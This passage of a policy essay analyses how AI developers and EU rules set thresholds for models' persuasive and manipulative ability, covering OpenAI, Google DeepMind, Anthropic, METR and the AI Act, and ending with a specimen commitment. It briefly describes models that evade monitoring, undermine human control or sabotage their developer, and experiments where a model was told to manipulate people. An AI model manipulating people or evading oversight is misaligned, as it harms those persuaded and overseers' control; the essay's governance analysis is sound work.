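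Anthropic's caution has some appeal, because a company that promises to act at a level it can't describe may later find the promise was empty. But waiting for a threshold free of borderline cases would be harder to justify, because better research may never provide one. Anthropic has had similar trouble with capabilities its policy does cover. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected.

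### Manipulation in OpenAI's later documents

OpenAI has brought manipulation back in one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with hacking, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and loss of control over a model. Its bar for severity is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, since a risk can qualify if a model might materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

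OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory, says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is the closest OpenAI has come to saying it made the removal partly because the risk is hard to measure, but it came 13 months later.

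Vagueness is also not a conclusive reason to leave out the tiers for persuasion. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory too, and it wrote them anyway. The top one describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can evade monitoring, and "most complex projects" has many borderline cases. If OpenAI can describe that level provisionally, it could do the same for a model that changes people's behaviour.

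The gap matters because OpenAI promises in the same document not to release a model while its remaining risk is above an acceptable level. A reader can look up the tiers for hacking and form some idea of what OpenAI would find unacceptable, but there are no equivalent tiers for manipulation.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it had still described in May as the foundation of its approach. Constantin attributes the rewrite to the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes new measures for monitoring models, securing them and training them to behave as intended, but none aimed at persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the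 announcement of the April 2025 framework. By early November, when CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported a new rating under the framework, OpenAI had apparently not restored persuasion to it.

### Arguments for dropping a vague commitment

A vague commitment can make people feel safer than they are. Suppose an election regulator reads that a new model "has not reached" a company's manipulation threshold and decides not to pay for its own study. If the company has never said what would count as reaching the threshold, the regulator has passed up a useful study and relied on the company's opinion instead. Without the commitment, the regulator would at least have known that nobody had made a promise.

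Dropping the commitment can also give false assurance, because people draw conclusions from what a company leaves out. A reader who sees that OpenAI tracks biological weapons, hacking and self-improving AI may infer that it has looked into persuasion and found it harmless. Fortune reported in a headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk", although OpenAI had said only that the risk didn't fit its criteria.

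A better reason to drop the commitment is that the effort could go towards more severe risks. Agarwal told Axios that the 2025 changes would direct more of the company's work towards the most severe ones. Persuasion is expensive to test because the tests need people. A company would need about 4,200 participants to reliably detect the 4-point rise in petition signatures discussed earlier, and would have to recruit again for the next model. If the same staff could otherwise improve safeguards against biological weapons, a promise to test persuasion might make the world less safe overall. This argument is convincing for a small developer, but much less so for one that can afford to train the largest models.

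A company can also game a vague threshold by deciding, after it sees the results, that the effect isn't "substantial", though it can game a precise one by adjusting the test until the model scores just below it. But the worst outcome of gaming is that the company releases a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and a company with no threshold can do that anyway. Gaming does additional harm only if outsiders trust the result, so this objection is largely the same as the one about false assurance.

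### Arguments for keeping one

The best argument for keeping a vague commitment is that vague words still have clear cases. A 60-point rise in petition signatures is certainly a substantial change in behaviour, even if we can't say whether a 6-point rise is. A company that has promised to act on substantial changes would break its promise if it ignored the 60-point rise. If it deleted the promise because it couldn't classify the 6-point rise, it would no longer be committed to acting on the 60-point rise either.

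OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a vague threshold can affect what a company does. Under the 2025 framework, a model can reach the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" and "hardened" are both vague. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. It also paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security requirements. It didn't conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold until 1 September.

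The comparison has limits. Someone can check whether hacking software works, which makes it easier to agree on what a model has done, but a persuasion test would seldom give such a plain answer. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after the break-in at Hugging Face. Even so, it didn't treat borderline cases as a reason to ignore its threshold.

The thresholds that OpenAI kept are not obviously clearer than the one it dropped. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for novices, without specifying whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of them or all of them. It also calls the High level for hacking pretty vague. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by what it calls holistic judgement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for companies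 to share capability thresholds, and accepted that interpreting them would take some judgement. If vagueness were enough reason to drop a threshold, OpenAI would have had to drop several more.

A commitment may also push a company to measure what it has promised to watch. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on hundreds of people two months after adding its threshold, then ran a study of more than 10,000. The threshold may not have prompted these studies, since the company had already developed some of the tests when it announced the change, and its researchers might have run the studies anyway. But a company that has to state whether each new model has reached a threshold will find it awkward to have no evidence, and OpenAI no longer has to make such a statement about persuasion.

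The same pressure applies to safeguards. OpenAI says it will start work on them when a model seems likely to cross one of its thresholds, even before it has made a formal decision. Without a threshold for persuasion, its staff have no set point at which to begin. They would have to design safeguards after noticing the harm, and thezvi worries that by then some of the people who need to notice it will have been persuaded that all is well.

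Finally, a published commitment gives outsiders something to hold a company to, even if the company can rewrite it at will. The persuasion threshold made OpenAI's change of policy visible. The company had to publish the removal and offer some explanation, and thezvi could criticize it using its own definition of Critical. Anthropic never had to defend removing a persuasion threshold, because it had not adopted one. Precise wording evidently doesn't make a company keep its word, though. The first version of OpenAI's framework made a fairly specific promise that independent auditors would check its test results, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company ignored that promise.

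On balance, a large developer has more reason to keep a vague persuasion threshold than to drop it, as long as it tests its models and publishes the results. The election regulator could then check the results herself and say so if she thought a 6-point rise was substantial, even though the company disagreed. If the company publishes only its verdict, she is no better informed than she would be without the commitment, and may be misled by the verdict.

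## Ways to write a commitment around a vague threshold

If a developer keeps a persuasion threshold, the best wording depends on what the developer wants the trigger, the "if" part of the commitment, to achieve.

### What a trigger is for

A trigger has four main uses. It can bind a company in advance, let outsiders check whether the company has kept its promise, help rivals coordinate, and give people time to prepare. Some of these uses need a precise threshold much more than others.

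A company binds itself by deciding what it will do before it has a finished model and a launch date. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Each company chooses how much risk to accept, but because it chooses early, it can't loosen its standard just before a release. A vague trigger can bind a company this way in clear cases, such as the 60-point rise in petition signatures discussed earlier, but it hardly binds the company in borderline cases unless someone else decides whether the trigger has been met.

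Outsiders who want to check a promise, such as the election regulator in the earlier example, need the test and its results more than they need an exact threshold, which they can't use unless the company publishes it.

A precise threshold matters most when companies need to coordinate. Google says that some protective measures do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Suppose two companies have promised identity checks for any model that "substantially" changes behaviour. One takes this to mean that 5 extra people in every hundred change their behaviour, and the other takes it to mean 15. If a model's effect falls between 5 and 15, the stricter company inconveniences its customers with checks while its rival doesn't, and it can't accuse the rival of breaking a promise. It will soon be tempted to adopt the looser reading. If both had agreed on 10, neither could quietly loosen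 its standard, even if 10 was a poor choice.

Commitments to prepare depend least on a precise threshold. A company that has to build a system for detecting mass persuasion needs to know whether it will need the system in one year or five, but whether danger begins at 10 points or 12 makes little difference to the engineers.

A company can therefore leave "dangerous" vague if it makes something else exact, such as a test, a date or who decides. Companies and lawmakers have tried several ways of doing this.

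### A fixed number with scheduled reviews

The simplest way is to choose a number as the threshold, publish it before testing, and keep it unchanged until a review on a stated date. As with the benchmark dose in toxicology, nobody has to claim that harm begins at that number.

Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Engineers usually estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by 6. A model with 100 billion parameters comes to 9 × 10²⁴ if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and would be just over it with 17 trillion. Nobody thinks the extra 2 trillion tokens make a model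 dangerous, but the developer, its rivals and the regulator can all make this estimate and get about the same answer.

The disadvantage is that the number becomes outdated. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They write that the threshold may have been right when it covered a handful of models, but it could cover hundreds within a few years. They suggest raising it, letting companies contest the presumption quickly, or looking at what models can do instead of how much computing they took.

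They also recommend reviewing the code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Regular dates make the rules more predictable for companies and the reviews harder to abuse, since a company that can reconsider its threshold at any time can do so just as a model is about to cross it.

Even an honest review can change a numerical threshold a lot. METR has no models of its own to protect, and its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a non-binding template that companies can adapt. In the August edition, a model reached the level of concern for AI research if it could complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts 8 hours. The November edition raised this to 40 hours and also listed stronger security for such a model. A company that switched from the August edition to the November one would have raised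 its threshold fivefold in three months.

An outsider could at least see this change and ask whether any of the company's models fell between 8 and 40 hours. If the company had instead quietly begun to read "substantial" more generously, the outsider would have no numbers to compare. To make the check easier, a company could apply each new number only to models it hasn't yet tested, and publish how its recent models would have been judged under both the old and new numbers.

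A fixed number still measures only one kind of persuasion. A company with a threshold for petition signatures could train its model to be less likely to push people to sign petitions while leaving it very good at selling products. The model's score would improve, but it would be about as dangerous as before.

### A warning level below the danger

A company can also set its exact number well below the vague region, at a level everyone agrees is safe. It then doesn't have to say where danger begins. The edge of the safe region is vague too, but a company can pick a point clearly inside the region without knowing exactly where the edge is.

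How far below depends on how fast models improve, how long the safeguards take to build and how inaccurate the test is:

warning level = lowest borderline level − (yearly improvement × years needed to prepare) − test error.

Suppose models become borderline cases of dangerous persuasion once they get 10 extra people in a hundred to act. They improve by 6 points a year, the test can be wrong by 3 points, and the safeguards take six months to build. Subtracting 3 points for test error and 3 for six months of improvement gives a warning level of 4 points. If the safeguards took a year, the warning level would fall to 1 point. Almost every model would set off the warning, so the company would learn very little from it. A company that prepares some of its safeguards in advance can set a higher, more informative warning level.

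Google's alert thresholds work on this principle, and its experience with hacking shows how an early warning can help. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among its first models to reach the alert threshold for hacking. When Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all the old challenges, the company already had harder ones, so it could still judge whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL).

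The EU's code similarly requires companies that sign it to leave a safety margin for improvements to a model after testing, capabilities that tests fail to bring out, and safeguards that users get around. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have already reached. METR's template adds quick tests each time a model's effective training compute doubles, so that a company doesn't rely on a single assessment just before release.

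A warning level fails if nobody has a reasonable idea where the borderline cases begin. The example depended mostly on the figure of 10, and for persuasion that figure would be a guess. A company that gets many false alarms may also stop taking them seriously, or keep raising the level, as discussed in the section on small increases.

### Acting unless the danger can be ruled out

Most commitments require a company to act once it has evidence that a model is dangerous. Companies have sometimes reversed this burden of proof and acted because they couldn't show that a model was safe enough.

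In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models.

When the evidence doesn't let Google DeepMind rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level, it gives the model the formal status "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards accordingly. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think initially had this status for weapons. METR counts OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT Agent as a third such precautionary decision.

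The case for reversing the burden rests on a simple comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 units if the model is dangerous, but achieve nothing if it isn't. The loss they avert is then 20p on average, so they are worth their cost if

20p > 1, or p > 5%.

If there is a 3 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, the company would pay 1 for safeguards that avert an average loss of 0.6. At 10 per cent, the safeguards would avert an average loss of 2, so the company should use them even though the model is very probably harmless. If they would avert only half the loss, the company should use them only when the probability is above 10 per cent.

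The probability at which a company acts also depends on whose losses it counts. If it would bear only 2 of the 20 units itself and ignored the rest, it would wait until the probability of danger passed 50 per cent. Most of the harm from persuasion falls on voters and savers, so a company should include other people's losses in its loss estimates and settle those estimates before it has a model to release.

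This rule deals with uncertainty, but it doesn't make "dangerous" any less vague. Suppose a study suggests that a model gets 4 extra people in a hundred to act, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 2. The probability that the model is dangerous still depends on where we say danger begins.

| Extra people in a hundred at which danger begins | Probability that the model is dangerous | Should the company act? |
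|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | Yes |
| 7 | 7% | Yes |
| 8 | 2% | No |

A larger study wouldn't remove the problem. Even if it showed that the effect was exactly 7, the model would be dangerous by the first two definitions but not by the third. The company could avoid the word "dangerous" by estimating the harm at every size of effect and taking the average, but nobody has been able to work out how harm varies with the size of the effect.

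Google's newer threshold for models that might escape human control has the same limitation. A model reaches it if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". frontierrisk calls this definition notably vague and says it isn't clear which tests would determine whether a model meets it. Requiring Google to rule out the risk establishes what it should do when the evidence is incomplete, but doesn't define how much loss of control is significant.

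Severe harm is also often harder to rule out for persuasion than for weapons. A company can largely rule out help with biological weapons if a model fails basic biology questions. But even a mediocre persuader could do harm by talking to millions of people, so a company may be unable to rule out severe harm from any modern chatbot. A promise to act unless the company can rule out severe harm would then apply to every model. That would be reasonable if the promised action were an easy safeguard such as monitoring, but if it were holding the model back, the company might never release anything.

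A company could promise to act unless its study rules out a measurable effect, such as 10 extra people persuaded in every hundred. It could also use earlier decisions as a guide, as METR's template does for biological weapons. Under that template, a model that performs about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think counts as having reached the risk level unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. This gives companies a practical comparison, though the developers of those three models weren't sure the models were dangerous.

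### Responses that rise with the measurement

Reversing the burden is easier to accept if the response is mild at first. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a law smooth if gradual changes in conduct gradually change the legal result, and bumpy if a slight change in conduct sometimes makes an enormous difference and sometimes none. For example, a driver who was barely negligent may owe millions for an accident, while one who took slightly more care owes nothing. Kolber argues that many bumpy laws should be smoother.

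When a persuasion threshold triggers a single strict response, small errors in the test can have large consequences, which gives people a reason to argue about them. Suppose a company holds back any model that gets at least 10 extra people in a hundred to act. It would hold back a model at 10.1 just as it would one at 60, but not a model at 9.9.

Some safeguards can tighten gradually as a model becomes more persuasive. Suppose a company wants to stop any single account from persuading more than about 50 people a day. If the model persuades x of every hundred people it talks to, the company can limit each account to 5,000/x conversations a day.

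| People persuaded per hundred | Conversations allowed per account per day |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 5.1 | 980 |
| 10 | 500 |
| 20 | 250 |

The company doesn't need to decide whether a model at 5 or 5.1 is dangerous, because the difference would change the limit by only 20 conversations. It could adjust the share of accounts it investigates in the same way. A fraudster could get around the limit by opening more accounts, so the company would also have to look for coordinated accounts.

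Other measures make sense only if introduced in steps. The comparison of losses shows where to put the steps. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous model would cause a loss of 20, but that no single safeguard would prevent all of it.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it averts if the model is dangerous | Worth its cost if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for mass persuasion | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |
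| Identity checks for heavy users | 1 | A further 5 | 20% |
| Holding the model back | 6 | The remaining 10 | 60% |

A company that thought a model had a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous would adopt the first two measures and release the model, without having to choose between no measures and all of them.

Google took a step in this direction when it added tracked capability levels to its framework, though not for manipulation. When a model reaches one, Google requires a risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. If the model reaches the CCL above that level, Google also requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. frontierrisk welcomes this as good practice but points out that the two levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", which Google doesn't explain.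 Adding a level therefore created another vague line, although each line matters less if the response it triggers is small.

METR's template sets two numerical thresholds for hacking. Once a model can solve challenges that take experts 8 hours, the company checks the identity of anyone who wants access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. Once it can solve challenges that take 40 hours, the company adds background checks and usage limits, and presumes that it shouldn't publish the model's weights. The template is still bumpy by Kolber's definition, since a model at 39 hours gets the same treatment as one at 8, but it is less bumpy than a single threshold would be.

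A company can also release a model in stages, first to a few approved customers, then to paying users, then to everyone, and stop if it sees widespread misuse. But it can't publish the weights in stages, or take them back once they're published. A company that relies on graded responses therefore still needs at least one firm line, and it should place that line early.

Gradual responses may also make drift easier. If each new model requires only slightly more monitoring than the last, the board may never meet to ask whether the models have become too dangerous.

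### A broad standard and a named judge

A company could instead keep a vague phrase and name the person who will apply it. Legal scholars call an exact requirement a rule and a vague one a *standard*. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), argues that the two differ mainly in whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. Lawmakers who set a speed limit decide what is too fast before anyone drives, whereas if they ban "excessive speed", a court decides afterwards.

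Rules therefore cost more to write, while standards cost more each time somebody has to apply them or get advice about them. Suppose it costs 100 units to research and agree on a numerical persuasion threshold, and 1 unit to apply it to a model. A standard costs 20 to write and 6 to apply. For n models, the rule is cheaper if

100 + n < 20 + 6n, or n > 16.

A company with three major models a year would need more than five years to recover the cost of writing its own rule, and by then its threshold would probably be out of date. Ten such companies sharing one rule would recover the cost in about half a year. On these invented figures, an industry has much better reason to develop an exact threshold than a single company does.

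A standard also lets a judge consider features that a number leaves out, such as whether a model's effect is modest on average but severe among lonely people, or whether it disappears within a day. But nobody knows in advance what the judge will decide. This uncertainty should shrink as decisions are published, because companies can compare their next model with earlier ones. If a judge has found effects of 12 and 15 points substantial, a company with a model at 14 can guess what to expect.

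How well a vague standard works depends largely on who applies it. Google requires its "appropriate governance function" to approve the remaining risk before it releases a model that has reached a CCL. But according to frontierrisk, the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens if internal teams disagree. If an unnamed group inside the company applies a vague standard, outsiders can't predict its decision and may not learn how the group reached it.

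### The European Union's provisions on manipulation

European law has both a standard and a requirement for rules. The standard is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI system if four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
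3. People make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes "significant harm", or is reasonably likely to.

"Materially", "appreciably" and "significant" are all vague. The Commission's guidelines mention factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the people are, but don't include a way to weigh them. National authorities apply the ban and courts can review their decisions, so someone who breaks this law doesn't have the last word on what "significant" means, as a company with a voluntary commitment does. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

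The ban is still a poor substitute for a persuasion threshold. It concerns what a particular system does to people, so it wouldn't require a developer to prepare for the possibility that its next model might be much more persuasive. It also wouldn't cover a model that changes millions of votes with accurate but one-sided arguments if a court doesn't consider those arguments manipulative.

The European Commission's (2025) code of practice comes closer to an if-then commitment. It names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess. One is harmful manipulation, which it defines as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". For each of the four, a company must set "measurable" risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. A company may use different criteria for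 other risks if tiers aren't suitable, but not for these four, so it can't leave out the tiers for manipulation on the grounds that persuasion is too vague.

If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before it goes ahead. Where necessary, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, explains its safety margin and describes the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that companies have to publish summaries, so the public can scrutinize their decisions.

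The code doesn't say what the tiers should be, and companies have found the one for manipulation hard to write. METR based its template mainly on the code and filled in numbers for hacking and AI research. For manipulation, both the August and the November editions list safeguards, such as publishing a policy that prohibits manipulative uses. But the risk tier is just an ellipsis, so the template doesn't say what would trigger those safeguards. Elsewhere, the November edition lists "extreme and/or superhuman" persuasive ability as one sign that a model could sabotage its own developer.

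Google has a tier for manipulation, but it is debatable whether a "substantial" change in beliefs and behaviour can be measured. OpenAI's published *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such tier, which falls short of the code on a plain reading. But companies only have to publish a summary, so OpenAI may have told the AI Office more than it has told the public.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) complains that the code's language on manipulation and democracy is too abstract to act on. It wants the code to list concrete threats to elections, such as attempts to stop people voting. With such a list, companies would know what to test, but they would still have to decide how large an effect on turnout was too large.

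The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reports that the code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date for full enforcement of the underlying obligations. The AI Office chairs a taskforce where the signatories meet. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July they discussed how evidence from real use could supplement tests before release. Such evidence would be especially useful for manipulation, since tests with small bonuses and invented products reveal little about real harm.

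The AI Office can thus judge whether a company's manipulation tier is good enough. To do this, it will need staff who can assess a persuasion study. In their statement, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and paying technical staff much more than the usual government salary.

### A specimen commitment

These approaches work better together, because a number can settle most cases and a judge can deal with what the number leaves out. A company might write a persuasion commitment as follows (all numbers are illustrative).

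1. Before we release a new model, we will test the version with the fewest safeguards on three tasks: a petition, an investment and a health product. We will count how many more people in every hundred do what the model recommends than do so after reading a fixed set of cards. We will use the same cards, payments and questions until the next review.
2. We will use the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the task with the largest effect. We may repeat a test once with new people, but we must then combine both results.
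3. If the result is 8 or more, we will monitor for mass persuasion, limit the number of conversations per account and keep the model's weights private. We will also start building the safeguards for the next level.
4. If the result is 15 or more, we will not release the model until an outside panel agrees that our safeguards are adequate.
5. The panel will have three members whom we do not employ and cannot dismiss. It will see all our data. It may move a model up a level, but not down, if the effect is unusually lasting or falls heavily on vulnerable people. It will publish its reasons within 30 days.
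6. We will publish every result. We will review the numbers every two years, apply any change only to models we have not yet tested, and show how our last three models would have scored under the old and new numbers.

The fixed cards stop the baseline from rising with each release. The company must use the upper end of its estimate, so it gains nothing by running a small study. The panel can make the treatment stricter but not looser, because the company will already have strong reason to argue for a lower level.

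The Gemini 3 Pro experiments give a rough idea of how strict this is. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, it raised the share who staked money in the finance task from 52 to 62 per cent. That 10-point increase would put the model at the lower level or above. Some existing models might therefore require monitoring and conversation limits under this commitment, which may be a reason to change the 8-point threshold or to think that such measures are overdue.

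Suppose the company tests a borderline model with 2,000 people in each group, and the petition turns out to be the task with the largest effect. In the group that reads the cards, 600 people sign. In the group that talks with the model, 840 do. The difference is 12 people in every hundred, with a confidence interval from about 9 to 14.95. The model is at the lower level and just short of the upper one. If one more person had signed after talking with it, the top of the interval would have reached 15.

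The company has to monitor the model, limit its use and keep its weights private whichever side of the line the model falls on, so the commitment doesn't depend on the implausible claim that this one signature separates a safe model from a dangerous one. If the company had tested only 500 people in each group and found the same percentages, the upper end would have been about 18, and the company would have had to stop. If its next model raises the difference from 12 to 13, that model will reach the upper level, even though it is only slightly more persuasive than this one.

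The signature decides whether the company needs the panel's permission, so the panel looks at what the number leaves out. A month later, the researchers offer the same people a new petition on the same subject, and most of the model's effect remains. Among people over 65, the original difference was 25 percentage points. Two members of the panel vote to move the model up a level. The third objects that people give up nothing by signing a petition, and that older people who sign more readily haven't been harmed.

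More data about this model might not show which of them is right, because they agree on the facts and disagree about how much those facts matter. The company must still hold the model back until the panel accepts its safeguards, though the company and the third member can both publish their objections. When another model gets a similar result, the company will know how the panel treated this one, and the panel will have to explain why if it decides differently.
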